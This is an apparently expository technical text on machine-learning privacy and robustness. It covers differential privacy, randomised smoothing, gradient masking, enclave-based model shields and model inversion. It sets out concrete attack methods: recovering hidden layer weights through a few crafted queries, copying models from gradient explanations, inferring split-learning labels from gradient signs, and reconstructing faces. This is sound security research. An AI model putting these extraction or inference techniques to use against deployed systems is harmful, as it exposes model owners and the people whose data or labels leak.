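Private training prevents this by counting each release against a privacy budget. A client sends a noisy gradient once. By the formula above, 10,000 releases would use 100 times as much of the budget as one release, and the client can refuse to send more.

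A prediction service is meant to answer queries, so if it adds noise to its scores, an attacker can repeat each query and average the results, as with the randomised image defences. The noise does make an exact measurement take many more queries. Measuring all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient with 10,000 repetitions would take about 61 million.

Even a rough estimate of the input gradient helps the attacker. In the linear example with 3,072 inputs, the best alteration moved the score by 0.96, and random changes typically moved it by 0.017. If the attacker measures each gradient entry once and gets 54% of the signs right, the alteration moves the score by about 0.077 on average, more than four times as much as a typical random change. With 100 measurements per entry, 84% of the signs are right and the attacker gets about two thirds of the full effect.

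DP-SGD adds noise to the parameter gradients during training. The noise affects the finished weights, which don't change from one query to the next. An attacker with a copy of the model can therefore run a backward pass and get its exact input gradient, with no noise to average away. The privacy guarantee still holds because it covers the training records, not the input the attacker supplies.

### Noise as part of the classifier

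Randomised smoothing makes noise part of the model's definition. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the input and labels the result with an ordinary network. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and returns the most common label.

Voting over noisy copies of an input changes which inputs the model gets wrong. Suppose the ordinary network gives the wrong label only in a strip 0.01 wide beside a photograph. An attacker who finds the strip can fool that network. With noise of σ = 0.5, a noisy copy lands in the strip less than 1% of the time, so the wrong votes can't change the answer.

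In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that no alteration shorter than R can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common labels under the noise. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2, then Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, so the radius is 0.25 · 1.68, or about 0.42.

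The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noisy inputs, one around the original and one around the altered version. If the original and altered inputs are close together, many noisy copies could have come from either, so no network can label the two clouds very differently. In the worst case, an alteration of length t lowers the leading label's probability from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − t/σ). In the example, an alteration of length 0.2 can lower it from 80% to no less than 67%, and one of length 0.42 can lower it to 50%, where the runner-up could tie with it.

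The same reasoning underlies differential privacy, which keeps the results of training on two similar datasets hard to tell apart. In 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues used its concepts to certify predictions in this way (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020, *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*).

The guarantee that no adversarial example exists within the radius holds even if the attacker knows the weights, σ and the method, and averages as many gradients as they like.

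The radius measures the length of the whole alteration, unlike the per-entry limits used for PGD. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an alteration of length 0.42 changes each colour value by about two of the 256 brightness levels, compared with the usual limit of eight. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise. The network therefore needs training on noisy pictures. In the results that *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) collects, one earlier method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images with such training and 10.2% without it, about the rate of guessing among ten labels. (That test used uniform noise and a radius of 0.5 for the sum of all the changes.)

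The defender also has to average over noisy samples, because nobody can compute p₁ exactly for a large network. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p₁ is above 0.933, which certifies a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies agree, the radius is about 1.9. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that certification usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, and that existing methods still wrongly certify an image in up to about one case in a thousand. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports cutting the computation almost tenfold by approximating how the noise passes through the network.

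### Private training can mask input gradients

The noise that DP-SGD adds to training does not necessarily make a model more robust. Tursynbek and colleagues found that, on handwritten digits, a network trained with DP-SGD at moderate settings (σ = 1.3 and C = 1) was less robust than an ordinary network. The private network's accuracy on unaltered digits was 96.5%, against 99.1% for the ordinary network. Under 40 steps of PGD with ε = 0.1, the gap widened to 60.9% against 80.4%.

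The private network seemed to improve with a larger clipping limit, C. As Tursynbek and colleagues raised ε, its accuracy under the one-step attack levelled off, and it did so at a higher level for larger C. They concluded that privacy and robustness don't always conflict, and suggested that noisy gradients help training find better solutions. But accuracy that stops falling as ε grows is also a warning sign of gradient masking.

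In *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger repeated the tests and added attacks that don't need the gradient. With σ = 2 and C = 10, PGD stopped improving against the private network after about ten steps and never reached 100% success. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, succeeded 98.3% of the time against that network and 19.1% against the ordinary one. Many of the private network's gradients were zero, and the rest were very large.

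They then deliberately chose settings that produce masking. The table compares an attack that follows gradients with the Boundary Attack, and measures alterations by their total length.

| Training | Alteration the gradient attack needed to fool the network on every image | Boundary Attack's success within length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.20 | 19.1% |
| σ = 2, C = 5, 50 passes over the data | 1.34 | 95.3% |
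| σ = 2, C = 6, 40 passes | 1.64 | 80.7% |
| σ = 2, C = 7, 20 passes | 1.82 | 82.7% |

Judged by the gradient attack, all three private networks are more robust than the ordinary one. The Boundary Attack shows the opposite.

Boenisch and colleagues conclude that the earlier improvement was probably due to masking. Their evidence is strong for the network they built, but the effect depends on the design, since PGD never stalled on LeNet, their other network. With C = 1, the Boundary Attack fooled the private networks of both designs more often than the ordinary ones when alterations were limited to length 1, but less often when the limit was length 2. All these tests used small networks and handwritten digits, so they don't show how often masking occurs in larger private models.

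## Shielding part of the model in hardware on a client's device

Secure aggregation and added noise limit what a server can learn from a client's gradient. They do not protect the gradient from other software on the client's device, which holds the whole model and computes every gradient in ordinary memory. Several designs try to provide this protection by running part of the model in an enclave.

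### What fits in an enclave

An enclave is an area of a processor with its own protected memory. Other programs, including the operating system, can pass data in and get results back, but the hardware stops them from reading what is inside. Phones and other small devices mostly use TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that divides the device into a normal world for ordinary software and a secure world for a few trusted programs. A server can ask for remote attestation, which is evidence of the exact program an enclave is running. TrustZone has no built-in support for remote attestation, so developers have to add it.

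The main constraint is memory. *Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) puts the memory available to trusted programs at 3 to 5 MB. Queyrut and colleagues put it at up to 30 MB in some settings, but the large transformers they want to protect often exceed 500 MB. Enclaves are also slow. According to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023), running an entire model inside one makes it up to 50 times slower. Some graphics processors have a protected mode, but one such chip cost about $30,000 in mid-2024, over 15 times the price of an ordinary card (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *TEESlice*). Designers therefore put a few layers in the enclave and leave the rest outside.

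### Four shields and their attackers

| System | What the enclave holds | Attacker | Attack it should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ (2020) | The last layers | The device's owner | Finding out whether a record was in the training data |
| PPFL (2021) | Model parameters, on the devices and on the server | Clients and the server | The same, plus reconstructing data and inferring its properties |
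| GradSec (2022) | Any chosen layers | Anyone who controls a client's device | The same three attacks as PPFL |
| Pelta (2023) | The first layers | A client studying their own copy of the model | Making adversarial examples |

The first three systems hide parameter gradients. Ait Messaoud and colleagues built GradSec on top of DarkneTZ, and they assume an attacker with full control of the operating system and physical access to the device. The attacker could be malware that scans a phone's memory to steal its owner's data, or a participant who compares successive versions of the shared model to learn about other clients. GradSec keeps the training data in TrustZone's encrypted storage, because malware that could copy the data directly wouldn't need the gradients.

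GradSec doesn't hide anything from the federated server, because the client still sends its gradients to it after training. Ait Messaoud and colleagues assume that secure aggregation or the server's enclaves protect the gradients on the server side.

The attacker in Pelta follows the federated protocol but uses their copy of the model to make adversarial examples, which they try on other people's devices. Since the attacker supplies the image, the enclave has to hide the model rather than any data.

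### One chain and many branches

A network with three layers shows why the two kinds of shield face different problems. Write W₁, W₂ and W₃ for the weights and δ₃ for the local error at the last layer. D₁ and D₂ stand for multiplying each entry by the slope of the activation function. The input gradient is then a single product:

dL/dx = W₁ᵀ D₁ W₂ᵀ D₂ W₃ᵀ δ₃

An attacker who lacks W₁ can calculate everything to its right in the chain but can't calculate the input gradient. The shielded layer has to be at the input end. Queyrut and colleagues explain that masking only a middle layer is useless during training, because the layers below it still need correct gradients. The enclave would have to return an error that had already passed through the hidden weights, and the attacker could continue backpropagating from there to the input.

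Each layer also has its own parameter gradient:

dL/dW₁ = δ₁xᵀ,  dL/dW₂ = δ₂a₁ᵀ,  dL/dW₃ = δ₃a₂ᵀ

Each parameter gradient branches off the backpropagation chain separately and contains the activations of the layer below it. Removing the gradient of W₁ therefore leaves the other two parameter gradients intact.

In the example network, suppose the enclave hides the hidden layer's gradient for the private input (1, 2). The observer can still see the output layer's weight gradient, (−2, −1), and its bias gradient, −1. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the hidden activations, (2, 1). If the observer also has the hidden layer's weights, they can solve x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 2 and −x₁ + x₂ = 1 to recover (1, 2). To prevent this, the enclave has to hide those weights as well as the gradient, but the observer still has the activations (2, 1), which summarise the private input.

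Attacks on language models show how much the separate branches can reveal. The gradient of the embedding table reveals which words a client used but not, as Zhu and colleagues note, their order. *DAGER* (2024) recovers exact text without that gradient, using the gradients of the attention layers, where a transformer combines information from different words. *SOMP* (2026) takes the gradient of one set of weights in the first attention layer and splits it into a slice for each of the layer's parallel parts, or heads. The pattern of zeros in these slices helps rule out words the client didn't use.

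Training only a small part of the model doesn't stop the leak either. In *MineGrad*, clients use LoRA, a common way to save computation, in which they freeze the main layers and train only the final classifier and some small added tables of weights. A malicious server sets the frozen weights so that each layer passes the word embeddings through unchanged. The gradient from each layer then exposes the words at a different set of positions in the text.

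Image transformers have a similar weakness. They cut a picture into patches and add a list of learned numbers to each patch to mark its position. *APRIL* (2021) found that these position values make it possible to invert the gradient. Because the model only adds them, their gradient equals the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, just as a bias gradient equals the local error.

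These text and image attacks use gradients that a server receives, so an enclave on the phone wouldn't stop them. But they show that an observer can carry out an attack using gradients from only some of the layers.

### GradSec's tests

For each layer in the enclave, GradSec hides the weights, the inputs, the outputs before activation and the local error. Hiding the gradient alone would fail because an attacker could recover it from the difference between the weights before and after a training step, or by multiplying the local error by the layer's input.

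Ait Messaoud and colleagues tested GradSec mainly on LeNet-5, a small image classifier with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They scored two of their attacks on a scale from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect.

| Attack | Without a shield | Layers in the enclave | With the shield | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing a training image | Close copy | Layer 2 | Blurry image | 20% |
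| Finding out whether a record was used | 0.95 | Layer 5 | 0.85 | 212% |
| Inferring a property of the data | 0.99 | Any one layer | 0.99 | 19% to 212% |
| Inferring a property of the data | 0.99 | Two layers, changing between rounds | 0.78 | 58% |

The reconstruction attack relies on the early layers, which respond to edges and other fine detail. The attack that detects whether a record was used in training relies on the last layer. A defender who wants to stop both has to protect layers 2 and 5 at the same time. DarkneTZ can only shield consecutive layers, so it would have to shield all four from 2 to 5. GradSec can shield the two separately, which takes 1.27 MB of enclave memory instead of 1.84 MB. Training still takes more than three times as long as without a shield, mostly because of the time spent allocating memory for the large last layer.

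The third attack is meant to reveal, for instance, whether a client's photographs show people of a particular gender. Its evidence is spread over every layer, so hiding any single layer made no difference. Permanently hiding four layers lowered the attack's score only to 0.85. Ait Messaoud and colleagues did better by hiding a window of two layers and moving it between rounds, which left gaps in the attacker's record of every layer. They kept the window on layers 3 and 4 for 60% of the rounds because, in a search over schedules, this had weakened the attack most.

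The results support the defence less strongly than the table suggests. Even with the moving window, the property attack never scored below 0.77, well above guessing. The researchers also didn't attack a running enclave. Instead, they deleted the hidden layers' entries from the attacker's data, and for the property attack they filled the gaps with averages. An attacker who estimated the missing values more accurately might score higher.

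The algebra suggests that an attacker could rebuild a shielded layer's gradient exactly, without knowing its weights. Suppose only layer 2 is in the enclave. Its gradient is δ₂a₁ᵀ, and the attacker can see or calculate a₁ because layer 1 runs outside. Layer 3 also runs outside, which gives them W₃ᵀδ₃, the derivative of the loss with respect to layer 2's output. Multiplying this elementwise by the slopes of layer 2's activation function gives δ₂, and when the function is ReLU or sigmoid, the attacker can calculate those slopes from the same output.

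GradSec's published formulas suggest that hiding a single middle layer protects its weights but not its gradient, though this is an inference that the experiments neither confirm nor rule out. Hiding the first or last layer would be safer, because the attacker can't see the private data that enters the first layer and has no layer above the last one from which to calculate its error.

### How Pelta hides the input gradient

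Pelta puts the first operations of the model in the enclave, together with their weights and intermediate results. In the image transformer ViT-L/16, these operations cut the picture into patches, multiply each patch by a table of weights and add the position values. In the convolutional network ResNet-56, they are the first convolution, the normalisation after it and ReLU.

In the example network, Pelta would shield the hidden layer. The attacker could enter (1, 2) and calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to the hidden activations, (−0.5, 1), but would need W₁ to calculate the input gradient. The true weights give an input gradient of (−1.5, 0.75). A layer whose rows were (0, 1) and (1, 0) would also turn (1, 2) into (2, 1), but its input gradient would be (1, −0.5). Both signs are reversed, so an attacker who guessed those weights would change the input in a direction that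 lowers the loss.

Queyrut and colleagues tested Pelta on 1,000 images that each model classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack is 100%. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), before and after shielding. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Model | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 57.2% → 99.3% | 1.2% → 99.2% | 0% → 90.6% |
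| ViT-B/16 | 38.6% → 91.2% | 0% → 96.2% | 0% → 88.9% |
| ResNet-56 | 23.9% → 75.6% | 0% → 81.3% | 0% → 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 84.8% → 90.9% | 0% → 74.1% | 0% → 57.3% |

The shield protects transformers better than convolutional networks such as ResNet-56 and BiT. Queyrut and colleagues suggest this is because a convolution keeps the layout of the picture. The error that reaches the first visible layer of BiT still shows roughly which areas matter, and the attacker can enlarge it to the size of the image. A transformer's first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers that has no such layout. Queyrut and colleagues recommend hiding more layers of convolutional networks.

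They also tested the shield on a pair of models, ViT-L/16 and BiT, with one of the two chosen at random to classify each image. Under an attack designed for both models, the pair's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.2% with neither shielded and 98.8% with both shielded. Random changes of the same size left accuracy at 98.9%, so the attack on the fully shielded pair was no better than noise. When only ViT-L/16 was shielded, the attack concentrated on BiT and cut its accuracy to 0.3%.

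Queyrut and colleagues estimate that the shield for ViT-L/16 needs about 15 MB, or 1.34% of the model, based on the total size of the hidden numbers. That fits within the 30 MB they mention but not within the 3 to 5 MB given by Ait Messaoud and colleagues. Queyrut and colleagues simulated the shield by withholding the hidden numbers from the attack, and left measuring its speed on real devices to later work.

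### What Pelta's attacker was not allowed to do

Queyrut and colleagues call Pelta a gradient masking defence and accept that BPDA, which replaces a missing step with a stand-in, is the natural attack on it. They argue that this attack is difficult in federated learning because the attacker has little time before the server replaces the model and, knowing nothing about the first layers' weights, would have to train the stand-in. The more of the model the enclave hides, the closer this training comes to repeating that of the whole federation.

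This is a reasonable argument, but the experiments don't test it. The attacker's stand-in was an untrained enlarging step with random weights. A BPDA stand-in should resemble the operation it replaces, and a random one doesn't. The high scores therefore show that an attacker can't do much with the visible error alone, but not how long it would take to train a proper stand-in, which Queyrut and colleagues list as future work.

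The results also show a warning sign of gradient masking, because a one-step attack was more effective than a repeated one. The shielded ResNet-56 kept 75.6% accuracy under the one-step attack and 81.3% under 20 steps of PGD. The one-step attack was also more effective against ViT-B/16.

An attacker may not need to train a stand-in. The hidden layers' final output has to leave the enclave, because the rest of the model runs outside and needs it. In the example network, changing the input from (1, 2) to (1.01, 2) changes the hidden activations from (2, 1) to (2.01, 0.99), which shows that the weights on x₁ are 1 and −1. One more run, with (1, 2.01), reveals the weights on x₂. More generally, Li and colleagues point out that if an enclave holds one convolutional layer and an attacker can see its inputs and outputs, the attacker can find the weights by solving linear equations.

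Queyrut and colleagues anticipated this, so they hide either two sets of learned weights or an operation that can't be undone. For ViT-L/16, though, the two sets are the patch weights and the position values, and the position values are added to the output of the patch weights. An attacker could get the position values alone by sending an image of zeros, then find the patch weights by sending images with a different colour value set to 1 in each patch. A patch has 768 colour values, and the 196 patches in a 224 by 224 pixel image share the same weights, so four of these images would be enough to recover them all. The attacker could then compute the input gradient exactly. Queyrut and colleagues did not test this attack, which is also inferred from the published design and assumes that the attacker can read the output as it leaves the enclave.

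Queyrut and colleagues also state that Pelta offers no defence against black-box attacks. The four queries that measured the example network's input gradient from outside would still give (−1.5, 0.75) with the hidden layer in an enclave, because the enclave doesn't change the model's outputs.

### Rebuilding the hidden part from public models

Many developers start from a public model and train it further on their own data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this helps an attacker rebuild the part of a model that an enclave hides. Their attacker downloads a public model with the same structure and replaces the corresponding layers with the ones visible outside the enclave. The attacker then trains the result on the target model's outputs, using a number of queries that is less than 1% of the number of training examples.

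They tested five types of partial shield and compared the accuracy of the stolen copy with that of a copy made when the whole model was in the enclave. In their summary, copies stolen through partial shields were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate, and copies stolen with no shield were 4.24 times as accurate. Their detailed results are slightly worse for the defender, with ratios of 4.03 for designs that hide the first layers, as Pelta does, and 4.28 for no shield. Li and colleagues extended the study from three main networks to five and found ratios of 4.10 for hiding the first layers and 4.57 for no shield.

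For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was 19.9% accurate when the enclave held the whole model, 93.9% when it held the first four layers, and 95.9% when nothing was shielded.

Zhang and colleagues also used the copies to make adversarial examples and tried them on the original models. When the enclave held only the last layer, as in their version of DarkneTZ, these examples fooled the original 95% to 100% of the time, compared with 4% to 27% when it held the whole model. To bring the success rate down to that lower level, designs that hide the first layers had to hide the entire model in 17 of 20 combinations of network and dataset.

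This implies that an attacker facing Pelta may not need to train a stand-in from scratch. They already have nearly 99% of ViT-L/16, and could fill in the rest from a public model and adjust it with a few queries. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on convolutional networks and didn't test Pelta. It also depends on the hidden layers resembling public ones. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest that the defender train the first layers themselves. That would remove the attacker's head start, but the defender would lose some of the benefit of starting from a public model.

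### Shields that hide more

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to training the model before dividing it. Training on private data changes every layer, so any layers left outside the enclave carry some of what the model learned. Their alternative, TEESlice, leaves a public model unchanged outside the enclave and trains small additional pieces to run inside it. In Li and colleagues' tests of TEESlice, an average of 3.4% of the computation took place in the enclave, and stolen copies were only 1.32 times as accurate as with the whole model inside.

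TEESlice also hides the numbers that pass between the enclave and the graphics processor. The enclave adds a random mask r to the values h before sending them out. The processor computes W(h + r) without receiving h itself, and the enclave subtracts Wr, which it has in advance, to get Wh. This works because the outside layers are linear. Similarly, the masks in secure aggregation cancel because the server only adds. *TBNet* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead puts a second, smaller network in the enclave. Data flows only from the outside network to the one inside, so an attacker cannot study the outputs of the inside network's hidden layers.

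Both designs aim to make stealing the model as hard as it would be if the user could only see its answers. No enclave can protect against adversarial examples better than this, and the attacker can still use query attacks and surrogate models. Adversarial examples made on copies stolen from TEESlice still fooled the original in up to 27% of cases, about the same as when the whole model was inside the enclave.

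### Attacks on the enclave itself

These defences assume that the enclave keeps its contents secret. Queyrut et al. and Zhang et al. do not consider side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing or power use. Li et al. also leave out physical attacks, reasoning that the gain may not be worth the time and effort. Ait Messaoud et al. describe enclaves as protecting programs even against physical attacks.

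That has become harder to defend for servers. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that each place a device between a server's processor and its memory. Battering RAM defeated protections on both Intel and AMD processors with a device that cost less than $50. TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment costing under $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a genuine enclave.

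These attacks target server hardware with plug-in memory, so they don't directly break TrustZone on a phone. They matter more for designs that rely on enclaves on the server, as GradSec can and Google's newer training system does, because those enclaves have to keep out the server's operator, who can physically open the machine.

Breaking into one phone's enclave would affect more people if the enclave shielded input gradients than if it shielded parameter gradients. An attacker who broke into an enclave shielding parameter gradients could read that phone's gradients and so learn about its owner's data, but other people's individual gradients would stay on their own phones. Pelta's hidden layers are the same on every phone, so an attacker could open the enclave in a phone they had bought, extract the hidden weights, compute the full input gradient and use it against everyone running that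 version of the model.

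## Cases where the two problems overlap

There are exceptions to the earlier rule that a parameter gradient reveals private data and an input gradient only helps an attacker find a harmful change.

### Input gradients that give away the model

Some services return input gradients on purpose. When a model refuses someone a loan or flags their medical scan, they may want an explanation. A common kind is a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affect the output, and the simplest saliency map is the input gradient. (These maps usually differentiate the output instead of the loss. For a model with one output, this changes the gradient only by a single factor.)

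Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, showed that input gradients can reveal a model's parameters. A linear model computes y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, so its input gradient is the list of weights, whatever the input. One gradient is enough to copy the model. Someone who sees only outputs needs one query per weight, or 784 queries if the input is a 28×28-pixel picture of a digit.

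Recovering the parameters of a network with a layer of ReLU neurons takes more work, because its input gradient depends on which neurons are on. Suppose a service runs the example network and returns its output and input gradient. At (1, 2) both hidden neurons are on and the gradient is (1.5, −0.75). At (2, 1) only the first is on and the gradient is (0.5, 0.25). The gradient is constant while the same neurons stay on, so a neuron must have switched somewhere between the two points. The difference between the gradients, (1, −1), is the second neuron's output weight times its row of hidden weights, −1 · (−1, 1).

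Milli and colleagues turn this into a method for any number of hidden neurons, h.

1. Pick a random line through the space of inputs and query the gradient at two distant points on it.
2. Query the midpoint, keep a half whose ends have different gradients, and repeat until the remaining stretch is so short that almost certainly only one neuron switches within it.
3. Subtract the gradients at its two ends to get that neuron's weights, multiplied by its output weight.
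4. Continue along the line to the next jump, until all h neurons are found.

The attacker cannot get the sign of the neuron's weights from the jump alone. A neuron with the opposite weights, (1, −1), and the same output weight would cause the same jump, because it switches on where the real one switches off. To find the sign, the attacker queries the outputs at 2h chosen points and solves a set of linear equations.

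The procedure takes about h log h queries for a network with h hidden neurons, however many entries the input has. The proof assumes that the network has no biases and that no neuron's weights are a linear combination of the others', so there can't be more hidden neurons than inputs.

For other networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the outputs and the input gradients of the hidden model. This is gradient matching with the roles of inputs and weights reversed, because the attacker knows the inputs and adjusts the weights.

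On handwritten digits, a copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only outputs. On CIFAR-10, copying the same kind of network took 100 queries instead of 10,000. Gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold for two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, made practically no difference.

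Withholding input gradients does protect the owner here, because the harm is that someone learns the weights. The argument that secrecy fails for input gradients concerned a different harm, the model making errors. The protection is limited because the service's outputs also depend on the weights. Milli and colleagues prove that an attacker can estimate each gradient by finite differences and then run the same search. For a two-layer network, withholding gradients multiplies the number of queries by roughly the number of input entries, which is a large factor for photographs but a small one for a loan application with 20 fields.

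### Explanations that describe a person

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use model explanations. Thirteen cover attacks that copy the model. In one of these, MEGEX, the attacker has no training data and invents the queries. On CIFAR-10 its copy reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million queries, while a similar attack without gradients needed 20 million. Other attacks use counterfactual explanations, which tell a user the smallest change that would have altered the decision and so show where the model's decision boundary lies. One such attack used 1,000 of these explanations to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time on census data.

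Turning explanations off doesn't stop every attack, because some attackers compute their own explanations from the model's predictions or from a surrogate model. Slightly altering the explanations may not help either. In one test, doing so changed the accuracy of the stolen copy of the model by at most 0.65 percentage points.

An explanation can also reveal the input it explains. Many tools report Shapley values, which divide a decision among the features of the input. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. If age has a weight of 0.2, the average age is 40, and a person's Shapley value for age is 5, anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out that the person is 40 + 5/0.2 = 65. The input gradient for age would be 0.2 for everybody, so it would not reveal the person's age.

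Here the attacker is reading somebody else's report, so the usual assumption that the attacker supplied the input fails. Differentially private training doesn't protect the person in the report, who may never have been in the training data. Oksuz and colleagues point out that it isn't designed to keep the model secret either. They recommend treating explanation reports as sensitive records and limiting who can read them and how long they are kept.

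### Labels in split learning

Suppose a media platform knows what its users read, and an advertiser knows which of them bought its product. They want to train a model together without exchanging these records. In split learning, the platform runs the lower layers on its own data and sends the resulting activations to the advertiser, which runs the upper layers and computes the loss. The advertiser then sends back the derivative of the loss with respect to the activations, which the platform needs to train its layers. The activations are the input to the upper layers, so the platform receives an input gradient for those layers.

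Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, showed that this gradient can reveal who bought the product. If the upper half computes a score s from the activations a, and p is the predicted probability of a purchase, the returned gradient is

dL/da = (p − y) · ds/da

The label y is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else, so the factor p − y is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else.

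Cutting the example network above its hidden layer, and training it with cross-entropy, gives these gradients.

| Input | Activations | p | Gradient if a buyer | Gradient if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 0.50 | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.5) |
| (2, 1) | (2.5, 0) | 0.78 | (−0.11, 0.22) | (0.39, −0.78) |

Buyers' gradients point in the opposite direction from other users' gradients, so the platform can sort its users into two groups without knowing the upper half's weights or predictions. Because purchases are rare, the smaller group is the buyers. With more layers above the cut, ds/da varies between users, but Li and colleagues found that any two of these derivatives still formed an acute angle, so the sign of p − y still separated the groups.

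The gradient's length also reveals the label. If the model predicts a 5% chance of buying for nearly everybody, the factor (the prediction minus the label) is 0.95 in size for a buyer and 0.05 for anyone else, so buyers' gradients are about 19 times as long.

Li and colleagues scored both attacks from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). On a set of online advertising records, the attack based on gradient length consistently scored above 0.9. The attack based on gradient direction scored 1, although in that test the attacker had one known buyer's gradient for comparison.

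The usual defences for parameter gradients don't fit this arrangement. Secure aggregation would give the platform only the sum of the gradients, but the platform needs a separate gradient for each user. Li and colleagues argue that differential privacy doesn't apply either, because it hides whether a person's record was used, and both companies already know that.

They propose adding noise in a particular pattern, a method they call Marvell. It puts extra noise along the line between the two groups' average gradients, where the label shows most clearly. Let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two groups' noisy gradients, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, added up in both directions. If K is below 4, no guess based on one gradient can score above

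½ + √K/2 − K/8

With K = 0.04, the limit is about 0.6. The method chooses the noise by assuming that each group's gradients follow a bell curve, so the limit holds in practice only to the extent that they do.

On skin-cancer images, the direction attack still scored above 0.9 after the researchers added heavy noise equally in all directions. Each gradient has 1,600 entries, so evenly spread noise puts only 1/1,600 of its power along the line the attack uses. Marvell reduced the score to about 0.6. As with private training, more noise makes the model less accurate. Li and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could do better by using the same person's gradients from earlier steps.

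Adding noise to the gradient doesn't stop every attack that recovers the labels. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attacker who attaches a new final layer to their own trained lower half, which has already learned to separate the classes, and fine-tunes it on a few labelled examples. In another attack, UnSplit, the attacker builds a stand-in for the upper half, computes the gradient for every possible label and picks the label whose gradient is closest to the real one, but this works mainly when the real upper half is about one layer deep. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025), Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues describe attacks that infer labels from the activations alone, and judge differential privacy insufficient against the more advanced attacks. *Training on Fake Labels* (2024) proposes a different defence in which the label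 owner trains on transformed labels instead of the real ones.

The general contrast assumed that anyone who sees an input gradient already has the data point. In split learning, the platform holds the input but another party holds the label, so the gradient returned to the platform leaks information about the label. Making that gradient independent of the label would remove the leak, but the lower layers could then learn nothing from the labels.

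### Rebuilding a typical member of a class

A model inversion attack starts from a trained model and a class, such as one person's name in a face recogniser, and looks for an input that the model confidently assigns to that class. An attacker with the weights can start from any image and repeatedly change it in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. PGD can steer an image towards a chosen label in the same way, but the image has to stay within ε of a real picture.

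In the example network with target 1, this search moves from (1, 2) to about (1.53, 1.73), where the output is 1. That point need not be a training example, because the search uses only the weights. Gradient inversion instead starts from a message computed on particular examples and can recover those examples exactly.

An image of a typical cat harms nobody, but when each class is one person, an image of a typical member shows that person's face, even if it matches none of the training photographs. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart demonstrated this in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), recovering recognisable faces from face recognition models using only the person's name and access to the model. They concluded that simple measures, such as rounding the confidence values, could prevent these attacks with little loss of usefulness.

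Deep networks were harder to invert because following the gradient usually leads to an image that looks like noise but that the network assigns to the class with high confidence. This is to be expected if the network's region for a class extends in nearly every direction, as Salvatore and colleagues found. *The Secret Revealer* describes an attack that uses a generative model to invert deep networks with high success rates. Later attacks of this kind search over a face generator's input code, as some gradient inversion attacks do, so every candidate looks like a face.

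*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* gives evidence that model inversion attacks recover what a class looks like, not stored examples. The researchers trained a network on faces with randomly shuffled names, so it could fit the data only by memorising each photograph. The network matched 99.6% of the shuffled training labels, but model inversion failed completely. In another test, deleting over 97% of the pixels in every training photograph gave no significant protection.

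Some defences against model inversion work by interfering with the gradients that the attack follows. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested whether these defences survive an adapted attack, which differed from the standard one only in its loss function and a tenfold larger initial step size. They counted an attack as successful if a separate face classifier recognised the right person in the reconstruction. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 networks trained on photographs of celebrities. The last column scores the standard attack's images with an adversarially trained face classifier.

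| Target model | Standard attack | Best of standard and adapted attacks | Standard attack, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training, smaller ε | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, larger ε | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
| Training for non-robust features | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

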